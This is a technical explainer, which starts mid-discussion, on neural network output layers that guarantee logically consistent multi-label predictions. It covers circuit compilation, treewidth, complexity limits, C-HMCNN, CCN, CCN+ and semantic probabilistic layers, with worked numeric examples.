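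When the labels are independent, finding the most probable allowed assignment does not require determinism, because considering the same row twice doesn't change a maximum. This suggests that finding that assignment can be easier than computing $Z$.

### Decision diagrams

Researchers have named many families of circuits. Each further restriction permits more operations but can make the smallest circuit for a formula much larger.

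| Circuit family | Restriction | What it permits in time polynomial in its size |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable circuits (DNNF) | decomposable | finding the most probable allowed assignment, listing allowed assignments |
| Deterministic decomposable circuits (d-DNNF) | also deterministic | computing $Z$ and the entropy over allowed assignments |
| Sentential decision diagrams (SDD) | also split the labels according to one fixed tree | negating a circuit, joining two circuits that use the same tree |
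| Ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDD) | decide one label at a time, in one fixed order | the same for two circuits with the same order, and checking whether two circuits mean the same thing |

A binary decision diagram tests one label at each step and branches on the answer. *Phase Transition Behavior in Knowledge Compilation* (2020) defines it so that every path tests the labels in the same order. That order can greatly affect the diagram's size. For example, a constraint might require the two labels in each of 20 pairs to be equal. A diagram that tests the pairs one after another needs about 60 steps. A diagram that tests the first label of every pair before any of the second labels needs more than a million, because it must keep every combination of the first 20 answers separate.

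Sentential decision diagrams generalise the fixed variable order to a fixed tree. Ledaguenel and colleagues describe them as a standard choice in neurosymbolic systems, and Ahmed and colleagues used them in their experiments. Joining two diagrams lets a program compile each clause separately and then combine the results. Semantic probabilistic layers multiply a constraint circuit with a circuit for a learned distribution, which requires a similar match between the two.

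The way a task is encoded can also affect whether exact computation is practical. Ledaguenel and colleagues give the example of a benchmark in which a network must add handwritten multi-digit numbers. One group reported that existing neurosymbolic methods did not scale to long numbers and proposed an approximation. Another group then showed that a different encoding of the same task allows exact computation in time proportional to the number of digits.

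### Which constraints have small circuits

Treewidth is the best-known measure of how interconnected the labels in a formula are. It is based on a graph with a dot for each label and a line between any two labels that share a clause. If the graph is a tree, its treewidth is 1, and higher values mean that it is further from a tree. The exact definition arranges overlapping groups of labels in a tree, so that every clause fits inside one group and the groups that contain any given label are connected. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus 1, for the arrangement that makes this number smallest. The cat rule needs the groups {cat, animal} and {dog, animal}, so its treewidth is 1.

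Low treewidth helps because fixing a few labels cuts the formula into separate pieces. Once "animal" has a value, no clause connects "cat" to "dog", so the circuit can handle them separately and multiply the results. But it must account for every combination of values of the labels that are fixed together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with treewidth. A set of clauses with $k$ labels and treewidth $\tau$ has a sentential decision diagram of size on the order of $k \cdot 2^{\tau}$. For 1,860 labels, this is 3,720 at treewidth 1 and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ at treewidth 40.

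If every class in a hierarchy has at most one parent, the hierarchy has treewidth 1 and its circuit grows linearly with the number of classes. Exact computation is therefore practical even with thousands of labels.

A constraint with high treewidth can still have a small circuit. In "exactly one of 1,000 labels", every label shares a clause with every other, so the treewidth is 999, but the circuit described above is tiny. Ledaguenel and colleagues note that most constraints in the neurosymbolic literature have no fixed bound on treewidth, so they study common types individually. In the table below, "hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

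| Constraint | Computing $Z$ | Most probable allowed assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of classes | fast | fast |
| Tree of classes, with unrelated classes excluding each other | fast | fast |
| A fixed number of labels is true | fast | fast |
| Path through a graph without cycles | fast | fast |
| Hierarchy where classes can have several parents | hard | fast |
| Matching (chosen pairs share no member) | hard | fast |
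| Hierarchy with several parents and arbitrary exclusions | hard | hard |
| Path through a graph with cycles | hard | hard |

The exclusions in the second row reduce the number of allowed assignments. If a photograph can show only one branch of the tree, each allowed assignment contains either one class and its ancestors or no classes, so 1,860 classes have only 1,861 allowed assignments.

The two rows where the columns differ matter most for guarantees. If "guide dog" sits below both "dog" and "working animal", the hierarchy is no longer a tree, and $Z$ can become intractable when there are many such cases. The most probable allowed assignment can still be found quickly, because the problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut in a graph. A user with such a hierarchy therefore can't rely on exact semantic loss for training at scale, but can apply the formula only at prediction time, which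 doesn't require $Z$ and still guarantees that every prediction satisfies the constraint.

Matching also shows that an easy problem can lack a small decomposable circuit. A standard algorithm finds the best matching in polynomial time, but Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that decomposable circuits for matchings on a square grid grow exponentially with the grid's side. Their proof uses a theorem by Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues (2018). *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* proves that the smallest decomposable circuit is exponential in the treewidth for formulas without negation, when there is a fixed limit on the length of clauses and on how often each label appears. The theorem doesn't apply to "exactly one of 1,000" because each label appears in 1,000 clauses.

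Paths on the Warcraft maps fall in the hardest row because the grid has cycles. Ahmed and colleagues made the calculation feasible by allowing only paths of at most 29 steps, the length of the longest path in their training set. Ledaguenel and colleagues object that the method would not extend to larger grids, and that a test map could have a longer correct path, which the layer would forbid. The layer would then predict a valid but incorrect path.

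### A limit on every design

If an output layer accepted any formula and any scores, and always returned a satisfying assignment within a known polynomial time when one exists, we could use it to decide in polynomial time whether any formula is satisfiable. We could run the layer on the formula with arbitrary scores, stop at the time limit, and check any output against the formula, which is easy. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the layer returns an output that passes the check, because the layer would have returned a satisfying assignment if one existed.

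This procedure solves the *satisfiability problem*, which is to decide whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Solving it in polynomial time would mean that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time (P = NP), which most computer scientists think is false. If they are right, every layer must reject some formulas, take more than polynomial time on some, or sometimes return a forbidden answer.

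The argument applies however the layer works, whether it uses a circuit, a solver that searches for an answer or a network of any size. Training can't help, because a hard guarantee has to hold for any weights. But the argument concerns the worst case over all formulas, so it is no obstacle for hierarchies without exclusions, where answering "no" for every label is always allowed.

### What compiling in advance changes

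The formula is usually fixed before training, so a compiler can spend hours turning it into a circuit that the network then uses millions of times. The satisfiability argument no longer applies directly, because a layer could store one satisfying assignment for that formula and return it for every photograph. Its predictions would always satisfy the constraint, but they would be useless for classification.

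A useful layer has to respond to the scores, for example by returning the most probable allowed assignment. Such a layer can also be used to test what its formula implies. To test whether the formula implies "a or b", one can give both labels the same strongly negative score and every other label a score of 0. The layer then makes both labels false if the formula permits it, so if either comes out true, the formula implies the clause.

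A classical theorem therefore applies to the layer. Darwiche and Marquis use this theorem and credit it to Selman and Kautz and to Cadoli and Donini. Under the theorem, no method can turn every formula into a data structure of polynomial size that answers such questions in polynomial time, unless NP lies inside a class called P/poly. P/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of a short hint that depends only on the length of the input. If it contained NP, much of the accepted picture of computational difficulty would be wrong, which experts consider very unlikely. The theorem holds however long the compiler runs, so for some formulas a layer of this kind must be very large or very slow.

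There is now an unconditional proof that some formulas have no small decomposable circuit, which Darwiche and Marquis had left as an open problem. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2014) constructs such formulas from networks that have few connections per node but are very hard to cut apart. Every clause has the form "a or b", and each label need appear only three times, yet the smallest decomposable circuit grows exponentially with the number of labels. In the proof, every satisfying assignment passes through one of a set of bottleneck nodes in the circuit. Each of these nodes forces a fixed fraction of the labels to be true, so it covers only a tiny share of the satisfying assignments, and the circuit needs exponentially many of them. For ordered binary decision diagrams, *On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs* (2014) gives a matching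 upper bound, showing that no set of clauses on $n$ labels needs more than about $2^n$ steps.

A constraint is compiled into a circuit once, so the user knows the circuit's size before training starts. Every later calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the circuit, whatever the network outputs, and graphics processors can do much of it in parallel. Ahmed and colleagues argue that real constraints usually compile well because they contain many repeated subproblems, which a compiler builds once. The same circuit can also handle some variation between examples. If a grid has missing connections, for instance, the program can set those labels to false instead of compiling a new circuit.

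A circuit's fixed amount of computation is also a disadvantage, because it doesn't shrink when the network's predictions are confident. Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that a solver, which searches for the best assignment afresh for each input, can use the network's scores to skip much of the search, so it can be faster in practice.

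## How do constraint layers keep hierarchical labels consistent?

A network can obey a hierarchy of classes without computing $Z$ at all. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, put one extra layer on top of an ordinary network that gives each class a probability $p$. They call the result C-HMCNN, for "coherent hierarchical multi-label classification neural network". For each class $A$, the layer outputs the largest probability that the network gave to $A$ or to any of its subclasses:

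$$m_A = \max_{B \in D_A} p_B$$

$D_A$ is the set that contains $A$ and every class below it, at any depth. For the cat photograph, the score for "animal" rises from 0.4 to max(0.4, 0.8, 0.1) = 0.8. "Cat" and "dog" have no subclasses, so their scores stay at 0.8 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is now "cat and animal".

If $B$ is a subclass of $A$, every class in $D_B$ is also in $D_A$. The maximum $m_A$ is therefore taken over all the numbers used for $m_B$, so $m_A \ge m_B$. This guarantees that whenever $m_B$ reaches the threshold, $m_A$ does too.

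This holds for any probabilities, so the guarantee is hard. It also holds at every threshold, which rules out hierarchy violations as well as logical ones. The proof doesn't require each class to have only one parent, so hierarchies like the "guide dog" example, where $Z$ can be intractable, are no harder for this layer than trees.

The layer can only raise probabilities, so if the network wrongly predicts "cat", the output wrongly includes "animal" too. Many earlier systems instead lowered each subclass to the level of its parent, which would change the prediction for the same photograph to "nothing". Neither method compares the probabilities of the consistent label sets. If the network gives 0.51 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.01 to "animal", taking the maximum gives "cat and animal", although "nothing" is about 95 times as probable under the independence assumption. This is a drawback when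 someone adds the layer to a network that is already trained. If the network trains with the layer in place, a low probability for "animal" before the layer need not mean "not an animal", because the layer can use the "cat" probability to raise it.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz show why this freedom is useful with points in a square. The subclass is a small rectangle, and the parent class is that rectangle plus a larger one. When the small rectangle lies inside the large one, the parent is a single rectangle, which a small network learns best as a whole. When the rectangles are apart, the parent is two regions, which are easier to learn with separate outputs. The researchers moved the small rectangle in nine steps from outside the large one to its centre. A network that learned both classes separately did poorly in the first three steps, and one that learned "subclass" and "parent but not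 subclass" got worse from the sixth step on. C-HMCNN did well throughout. It took the parent's value from the subclass for all points in the small rectangle when the rectangles were apart, for none when the small one was inside the large one, and for 85% in an arrangement halfway between.

### Why ordinary cross-entropy trains the wrong output

Suppose a photograph shows a horse, so that of the three labels only "animal" is true. Early in training, the network might give 0.3 to "cat", 0.1 to "animal" and less to "dog". The layer outputs 0.3 for "animal", but that number is the probability of "cat". Ordinary cross-entropy on the layer's outputs adds up $-\ln m_A$ for the true labels and $-\ln(1 - m_A)$ for the false ones:

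$$L = -\ln(1 - p_{\text{cat}}) - \ln(p_{\text{cat}}) + \dots$$

The first term lowers the probability for "cat", because the photograph shows no cat. The second term comes from the label "animal" and raises the probability for "cat", because that probability was the maximum. When it is 0.3, the second term has the stronger effect, so training raises the probability that the horse is a cat. The probability for "animal" doesn't appear in the loss, so training doesn't adjust it.

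The two forces balance when "cat" is at 0.5. If the network starts at 0.8, as in the running example, the gradient lowers "cat", but only toward 0.5, and "animal" still has a gradient of zero as long as it is below "cat". The problem is worse in deeper hierarchies. If a false class has $n$ true ancestors that all take their values from it, the balance point is $n/(n+1)$. With ten ancestors, cross-entropy raises the false class until it reaches 0.91.

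Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz fix this with a loss that uses the true labels $y$ inside the maximum:

$$L_A = -\,y_A \ln \max_{B \in D_A} (y_B\, p_B) \;-\; (1 - y_A) \ln\Bigl(1 - \max_{B \in D_A} p_B\Bigr)$$

The total loss is the sum over all classes. When $A$ is true, multiplying by $y_B$ sets the score of every subclass that is false for this photograph to zero, so only true classes can determine the maximum. For the horse, the maximum for "animal" becomes max(1 × 0.1, 0 × 0.3) = 0.1, and its loss is $-\ln 0.1$.

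| Label | Probability | Truth | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, special loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.3 | no | −1.90 | +1.43 |
| Animal | 0.1 | yes | 0 | −10 |

Training now lowers "cat" and raises "animal". If the photograph does show a cat, and "cat" has the higher probability, the two losses are identical. They train only "cat", and the layer raises "animal" as a result.

With the special loss, the gradient never has the wrong sign. When $A$ is true, the first term can only raise predictions for true classes. When $A$ is false, all of its subclasses are false because the true labels obey the hierarchy, so the second term can only lower predictions for false classes. In one test, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz used nine overlapping rectangles as classes and trained the same small network ten times with each loss. The average score was 0.974 with the special loss and 0.938 with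 cross-entropy, where 1 is perfect. The worst run scored 0.964 with the special loss and 0.871 with cross-entropy.

### Results on twenty datasets

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz then used 20 real datasets with between 46 and 4,166 classes. Sixteen concern gene functions, two contain medical images, one contains images of microalgae and one contains text. All are small, with between 692 and 7,000 training examples. The underlying network had two hidden layers. They compared their method with HMC-LMLP, which trains a network for each level of the hierarchy, Clus-Ens, an ensemble of decision trees, and two versions of a neural network called HMCN.

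The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are right, and recall is the share of true labels that the model predicts. Lowering the threshold for predicting a label usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, where 1 is best. Random guessing scores about 0.02 on the first dataset below.

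| Dataset | Classes | C-HMCNN | HMCN-F | Clus-Ens | HMC-LMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellcycle, smaller gene hierarchy | 499 | 0.255 | 0.252 | 0.227 | 0.207 |
| Gasch2, larger gene hierarchy | 4,128 | 0.414 | 0.465 | 0.395 | 0.371 |
| Diatoms, microalgae images | 398 | 0.758 | 0.530 | 0.501 | – |
| Enron, text | 56 | 0.756 | 0.724 | 0.696 | – |
| Average rank over all 20 | | 1.25 | 1.90 | 3.93 | 5.00 |

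C-HMCNN was best on 17 of the 20 datasets. Its margin over HMCN-F was below 0.01 on 13 of those 17, so the large gap on the microalgae images is an exception. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz took the HMCN figures from the HMCN paper because its code is not public, so they could not run it under the same conditions. Their statistical test still showed a significant difference (p = 0.006).

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz separated the effects of the layer and the loss by training the same network in three ways on eight of the gene datasets. All three guarantee that predictions respect the hierarchy. The first applied the layer only after training, the second trained through the layer with ordinary cross-entropy, and the third trained through it with the special loss. On Cellcycle, they scored 0.240, 0.238 and 0.255 respectively. Training through the layer with the ordinary loss was worse than adding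 the layer afterwards on six of the eight datasets. The special loss beat both alternatives on all eight, with an average gain of about 0.02 over adding the layer afterwards, and took about as many passes through the data. The accuracy gain therefore came from the special loss, while the layer alone guaranteed the hierarchy.

### Rules with several conditions

A hierarchy rule has one condition, such as "cat". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extend the layer to rules with any number of conditions, some of them negated. Their example is a medical image: if it shows the abdomen but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, it shows the lower abdomen. They call the extended model CCN, for "coherent-by-construction network". Its layer gives the conditions of a rule the value of the weakest one, counts "not $A$" as $1 - m_A$, and raises the conclusion to at least that value:

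$$m_{\text{lower}} = \max\bigl(p_{\text{lower}},\; \min(m_{\text{abdomen}},\, 1 - m_{\text{middle}},\, 1 - m_{\text{upper}})\bigr)$$

Suppose a rule requires the label "lower abdomen" when "abdomen" holds and "middle abdomen" and "upper abdomen" do not. If the network scores "abdomen" 0.9, "middle abdomen" 0.2, "upper abdomen" 0.3 and "lower abdomen" 0.4, the weakest condition is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the layer raises "lower abdomen" from 0.4 to 0.7. When all the conditions hold, each scores at least 0.5, so their minimum does too and the conclusion passes the threshold. Unlike the hierarchy guarantee, this one depends on the threshold, because $1 - m$ swaps scores above and below the threshold only at 0.5. Any other threshold needs a different formula for "not", chosen in advance.

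Negation can also make rules circular. The rules "if not a cat, then a dog" and "if not a dog, then a cat" mean that every photograph shows at least one of the two. If the network gives both labels 0.1 and the layer applies both rules, each label rises to 0.9. The layer would then report both animals, though one would be enough and the rules don't determine which. CCN therefore accepts only *stratified* rules, in which no chain of rules leads from a label back to itself through a negation. The layer can then compute the labels level by level, finishing each label before any rule uses its negation.

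For stratified rules, CCN's prediction contains every label the network predicted, plus only those the rules require. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that exactly one smallest such set exists, and that a program can find it in time proportional to the number of rules. A user can trace each added label to a chain of rules that starts from the network's predictions.

The loss must also change to suit the constraint layer. Suppose the labels are "cat", "animal" and "other animal", with the rule "if an animal and not a cat, then another animal". The photograph shows a cat, but the network gives 0.2 to "cat", 0.6 to "animal" and 0.3 to "other animal". The rule wrongly raises "other animal" to min(0.6, 1 − 0.2) = 0.6. Because this 0.6 came from the probability of "animal", ordinary cross-entropy then lowers "animal", even though that label is true. The actual error is that "cat" was too low.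 When a rule's conclusion is false, the modified loss therefore uses only the conditions that are false for the photograph, here "not a cat". Its gradient is −10 for "cat" and −1.67 for "animal", so training raises both.

The evidence that CCN improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence for hierarchies. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested it on 18 datasets of text, images, music and genes, and compared it with four multi-label methods to which they added the constraint layer after training. CCN had the best average rank on all six measures. But when they compared CCN with the same network with the layer added only after training, average precision differed by at most 0.012 on any dataset. The rules also came from a program that searched the datasets for patterns without exceptions. It required no minimum number of examples to support a rule, so some rules may be coincidences that new data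 would contradict.

A 2026 application of the CCN layer again shows how much the loss matters. In *Multi-label Complementary Labels Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, Gao, Anguita and colleagues add the layer to networks that learn from *complementary labels*, which name some classes that an example does not belong to and are cheaper to collect than full annotations. Their loss is applied to the layer's outputs and treats every class that the annotator has not ruled out as if it were present. They tested the method on 13 datasets with a linear model and a small neural network.

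Gao and colleagues' results are mixed, though they conclude that the layer consistently improves performance. One of their measures, one-error, is the share of examples for which the model's top label is wrong. With the linear model and the least information (a tenth of the training data and complementary labels covering a tenth of the classes), the layer lowered one-error on 11 of the 13 datasets. With the neural network, all the data and complementary labels covering half the classes, it raised one-error on nine, in one case from 0.470 to 0.959. This may be partly because, without the true labels, the loss can't be used to identify which subclass accounts for the parent label, so the layer can pass the training signal to the wrong output.

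### Any propositional constraint

CCN's rules always conclude that some label is true. They cannot express "a traffic light cannot be both red and green", because that clause contains only negated labels and the layer never lowers a probability. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *CCN+* with a layer that handles arbitrary propositional formulas. They have also applied the layer to driving scenes. Buleshnyi and colleagues describe the method as having a compile phase, which runs once before the network makes any predictions, and an apply phase, which runs for every input. Both phases depend on a label order that the user chooses.

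Take three labels that describe a single object, with the constraint that every cat is an animal and no animal is a vehicle:

$$(\neg \text{cat} \lor \text{animal}) \land (\neg \text{animal} \lor \neg \text{vehicle})$$

Let the order be cat, vehicle, animal. The compiler works backwards from the last label.

1. "Animal" appears in both clauses, which become the rules "if cat, then animal" and "if vehicle, then not animal". An object that was both a cat and a vehicle would have to be an animal and not be one, so the compiler adds the clause ¬cat ∨ ¬vehicle. It then sets "animal" aside.
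2. "Vehicle" appears only in the new clause, which becomes "if cat, then not vehicle".
3. No clauses are left for "cat", so its probability is free.

The first step uses *resolution*, which combines a clause "$C$ or $a$" with a clause "$D$ or not $a$" into "$C$ or $D$". The apply phase then goes through the labels in the chosen order. For each label $a$, the rules that require it set a lower limit $\ell_a$, which is the largest value among their conditions. The rules that forbid it set an upper limit $u_a$, which is 1 minus the largest value among theirs:

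$$m_a = \min\bigl(\max(p_a, \ell_a),\; u_a\bigr)$$

Suppose the network gives 0.8 to "cat", 0.7 to "vehicle" and 0.4 to "animal". "Cat" stays at 0.8, and "vehicle" falls to its upper limit of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. "Animal" must be at least 0.8 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it rises to 0.8, and the prediction is "cat" and "animal". Without the extra clause that limits "vehicle" based on "cat", "vehicle" would have stayed at 0.7, and "animal" would have had to be both at least 0.8 and at most 0.3.

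The same reasoning proves the guarantee for every satisfiable formula. If one rule required some label $a$ to be true and another required it to be false, then $C$ and $D$ would both be false for the labels already set. But the compiler passed the clause "$C$ or $D$" to those earlier labels, and the layer has already made it true. So the rules can't conflict, and each label can always take a value that satisfies all the clauses in its rules.

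### What the order changes and what the layer costs

Labels early in the order mostly keep their probabilities, and later labels have to adapt. The same network output can therefore lead to opposite predictions:

| Order | Cat | Vehicle | Animal | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, vehicle, animal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | cat and animal |
| vehicle, cat, animal | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | vehicle |
| animal, cat, vehicle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | vehicle |

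All three predictions satisfy the constraint, but which one the user gets depends on the order in which the layer adjusts the labels. Under the independence assumption, "cat and animal" has probability 0.096 and "vehicle" alone has 0.084, so two of the three orders fail to produce the most probable allowed assignment. The layer adjusts one label at a time without comparing whole assignments. On the artificial tasks of Buleshnyi and colleagues, it gained less accuracy than exact repair with a solver.

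The order of the labels also matters in a hierarchy. If subclasses come before their parents, CCN+ raises each parent to the level of its subclasses, as C-HMCNN does. If parents come first, it lowers the subclasses instead, and the photograph with "cat" at 0.8 and "animal" at 0.4 gets neither label. A network trained with the layer can adapt to either order, but the order still determines which outputs the network has to get right on its own.

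For a hierarchy, neither order produces any new clauses, so the layer needs little computation. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz compute C-HMCNN's layer in one step on a graphics processor, using a table with a row and a column for every class that marks which classes lie below which. The layer adds no trainable weights. For 4,130 classes, the table has about 17 million entries and fits easily in the memory of a modern processor. Passing the maxima up the hierarchy level by level would need only one comparison per link between a class and its parent, but would take as many steps as the hierarchy has levels.

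General clauses can take far more computation to compile. If a label appears un-negated in $r$ clauses and negated in $s$ clauses, removing it can create $r \times s$ new ones, which later steps combine again. Suppose 100 labels each imply "animal", and "animal" implies 100 others. If "animal" comes last in the order, the compiler removes it first and creates 10,000 clauses. If it comes first, the compiler removes it last and creates no new clauses, because each of the other labels appears in only one clause.

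Even with a good order, compilation can produce too many clauses. If the constraint has treewidth $\tau$, some order keeps every new clause within $\tau$ labels, so each step creates at most $3^\tau$ distinct clauses. This bound is useless for tightly connected constraints because their treewidth is large. The limit from the satisfiability problem also applies to the compiler, since the compiler derives a clause with no labels exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. The apply phase evaluates the compiled rules on every input, so a large set of rules also slows down each prediction.

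## How do semantic probabilistic layers enforce general logical constraints?

CCN+ adjusts labels one at a time, so its prediction depends on the order the user chose. A semantic probabilistic layer compares whole assignments instead. Ahmed and colleagues designed it in 2022 as a replacement for the last layer of any network. The layer multiplies the probability of each assignment by 1 if the constraint allows it and by 0 if not, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again:

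$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; c(y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\; c(y)$$

Here $q$ is the network's distribution over assignments, and $c(y)$ is 1 for allowed assignments and 0 for forbidden ones. If the labels are independent under $q$, $Z$ is the weighted model count that semantic loss uses. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.4 for animal, $Z$ is 0.508.

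| Assignment | Network's probability | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.108 | 0.213 |
| animal | 0.072 | 0.142 |
| dog, animal | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| cat, animal | 0.288 | 0.567 |
| cat, dog, animal | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| the three forbidden rows together | 0.492 | 0 |

The network gave "cat but not animal" the highest probability, 0.432. The layer reduces that probability to 0 and predicts "cat and animal". The factor of 0 doesn't depend on $q$, so the guarantee holds for any weights.

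The guarantee covers the most probable assignment and random samples from the distribution, but not predictions made by thresholding each label's probability separately. Suppose the rule is "exactly one of three labels" and the layer gives each of the three allowed assignments a probability of 1/3. Each label then has a probability of 1/3, so thresholding at 0.5 predicts no labels, which violates the rule.

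### Two consistent layers that disagree

Suppose the network gives 0.55 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.05 to "animal". C-HMCNN's layer raises "animal" to 0.55 and predicts "cat and animal". The semantic probabilistic layer with independent labels multiplies out the rows:

| Assignment | Network's probability | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.385 | 0.885 |
| cat, animal | 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.057 |
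| the other three allowed rows | 0.025 | 0.058 |

It predicts "nothing". Both predictions satisfy the constraint, but they are opposite readings of the photograph.

Either repair can be right. A low score for "animal" is evidence that the photograph doesn't show an animal if the network was trained with a separate loss on each label, but it may not be if the network was trained through the maximum. The guarantee gives no reason to prefer one repair, so a user has to compare them on labelled photographs.

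### Training through the layer

Ahmed and colleagues train the network to maximise the probability that the layer gives to the true assignment $y^*$. With independent labels, the loss splits into two familiar parts:

$$-\ln p(y^* \mid x) = \underbrace{-\ln q(y^* \mid x)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;-\; \underbrace{(-\ln Z)}_{\text{semantic loss}}$$

The layer therefore subtracts semantic loss from the cross-entropy, whereas ordinary training with semantic loss adds it. If the photograph in the running example shows a cat, the cross-entropy is 1.245 and the layer's loss is 1.245 − 0.677 = 0.568. Because the layer discards the forbidden rows, moving probability away from them does not by itself lower the loss, which depends only on the relative probabilities of the allowed rows.

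The gradients with respect to the scores show the difference. Training raises a score whose gradient is negative.

| Label | Truth | Cross-entropy alone | With semantic loss added (weight 1) | Through the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | yes | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
| Dog | no | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Animal | yes | −0.60 | −0.99 | −0.21 |

Semantic loss pushes "cat" down, almost cancelling the upward push from the true label. The semantic probabilistic layer raises "cat" more than "animal" because "animal" already has a probability of 0.79 among the allowed rows, while "cat" has only 0.63.

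The layer also makes semantic loss useless for learning from unlabelled data. The allowed rows always have a total probability of 1, so the semantic loss is always 0 and an unlabelled photograph provides no training signal.

An incorrect constraint is more harmful in the layer than in a loss. If someone adds the clause ¬cat ∨ ¬dog and a training photograph shows both animals, the layer gives the correct labels probability 0 and the training loss is infinite. To study such errors, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had language models translate written descriptions of rules into formulas, then used the formulas both in a semantic probabilistic layer and as semantic loss. A formula that is too strict makes some correct answers impossible for the layer to predict, and one that is too permissive allows some wrong answers, whereas in semantic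 loss the same mistakes only bias training. They nevertheless found that errors in the formulas could have little effect on the final predictions, as long as the formulas were syntactically valid.

### Multiplying two circuits

With three labels, a program can multiply $q$ and $c$ row by row in a table. For larger problems, Ahmed and colleagues represent both as circuits. The circuit for $c$ is the compiled constraint, with inputs of 1 or 0 and unweighted sums. The circuit for $q$ has weighted sums, and its inputs are label probabilities. A small extra network, called the gating function, computes these weights and probabilities from the summary $z$ of each photograph.

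To get $Z$, the layer needs the sum of $q \times c$ over all assignments, which requires a circuit for the product. Multiplying two sums is easy, because $(A + B)(C + D)$ is just a sum of four products. Multiplying two products can fail. Suppose a unit in $q$ multiplies a function of cat and dog by a function of animal. If the matching unit in $c$ splits the labels in the same way, the result regroups neatly:

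$$f(\text{cat}, \text{dog})\, g(\text{animal}) \times h(\text{cat}, \text{dog})\, k(\text{animal}) = \bigl[f h\bigr](\text{cat}, \text{dog}) \times \bigl[g k\bigr](\text{animal})$$

If $c$ instead separates "cat" from "dog and animal", some factors share a label however they are regrouped. The product is then not decomposable, so it can no longer be summed in one pass.

Two circuits are *compatible* if any product units that cover the same labels split them in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, for smooth, decomposable and compatible circuits, the layer computes its probabilities in time at most proportional to the size of $q$ times the size of $c$. This bound assumes that every unit of one circuit is paired with every unit of the other, and they note that the product circuit is smaller in practice.

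There are two main ways to make the circuits compatible. One is to build $q$ using the same tree of labels that the compiler used for the constraint. The other is to make the labels independent under $q$, which then factorizes over any split of the labels and so is compatible with every decomposable constraint circuit.

### Modelling correlated labels

Removing forbidden rows can make independent labels depend on each other. Suppose a photograph could show either a cat or a cushion, and the network gives 0.99 to "cat", 0.01 to "animal" and 0 to "dog". This puts 98% of the probability on the forbidden row "cat but not animal". The layer discards that row and renormalises, which leaves 49.7% on "cat and animal" and 49.7% on none of the three labels. Semantic loss would penalise the network's output heavily, but the layer turns it into a sensible distribution.

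This works only for dependencies that the constraint itself creates. If the photograph certainly shows an animal, and it is either a cat or a dog, the belief should be 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", with almost nothing on "both" or "neither". The constraint allows all four of these rows when "animal" is true, so rescaling leaves their proportions alone, and independence forces

$$P(\text{cat only}) \times P(\text{dog only}) = P(\text{both}) \times P(\text{neither})$$

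The best that independent labels can do is 0.25 for each row.

Ahmed and colleagues solve this with a mixture, which is a weighted average of several independent models:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \omega_m \prod_i q_m(y_i \mid x)$$

If one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, another does the reverse, and the two are weighted equally, then "cat only" and "dog only" each have a probability of about 0.45, and "both" and "neither" about 0.05 each. Every model in the mixture is compatible with any constraint circuit, so the layer can run the circuit once per model and add up the results. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of models, $M$. For the Warcraft maps, Ahmed and colleagues tried mixtures of 2, 4 and 8 models.

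### Using a single circuit

The layer can also work without a separate $q$. The gating function then sets the weights on the sums in the constraint circuit. For the cat rule, the circuit has two alternatives at the top: either "animal" is true and "cat" and "dog" can each be true or false, or all three labels are false. Suppose the gating function gives these alternatives weights of 0.787 and 0.213, and within the first gives 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog". Then the probability of "cat" and "animal" without "dog" is 0.787 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.567, as in the table at the start.

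The weights at each sum node add up to 1, so the probabilities of all assignments do too, and the layer doesn't have to compute $Z$. Forbidden assignments have probability 0 because no path through the circuit produces them.

The drawback is that the compiled constraint fixes the number of weights. The circuit above has only three free numbers, so given that there is an animal, cat and dog are independent again. Ahmed and colleagues add capacity by mixing several copies of the whole circuit and by replacing each sum with several weighted versions. If the constraint circuit is large, the gating function must output a very large number of weights, which slows training. In that case, they recommend using two circuits.

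They report that the extra capacity helped on all twelve hierarchical datasets. But the smallest version tested already had two copies of the circuit, so the comparison doesn't show how the unenlarged circuit would have done. More copies weren't always better. On the microalgae dataset Diatoms, the best version, with two copies, matched 54.68% of the validation examples exactly, while the worst, with eight, matched 46.61%.

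### Searching for the most probable assignment

If both circuits are deterministic, one pass that replaces each sum with a maximum finds exactly the most probable assignment that satisfies the constraint. A model with independent labels has no sums, so its circuit is deterministic.

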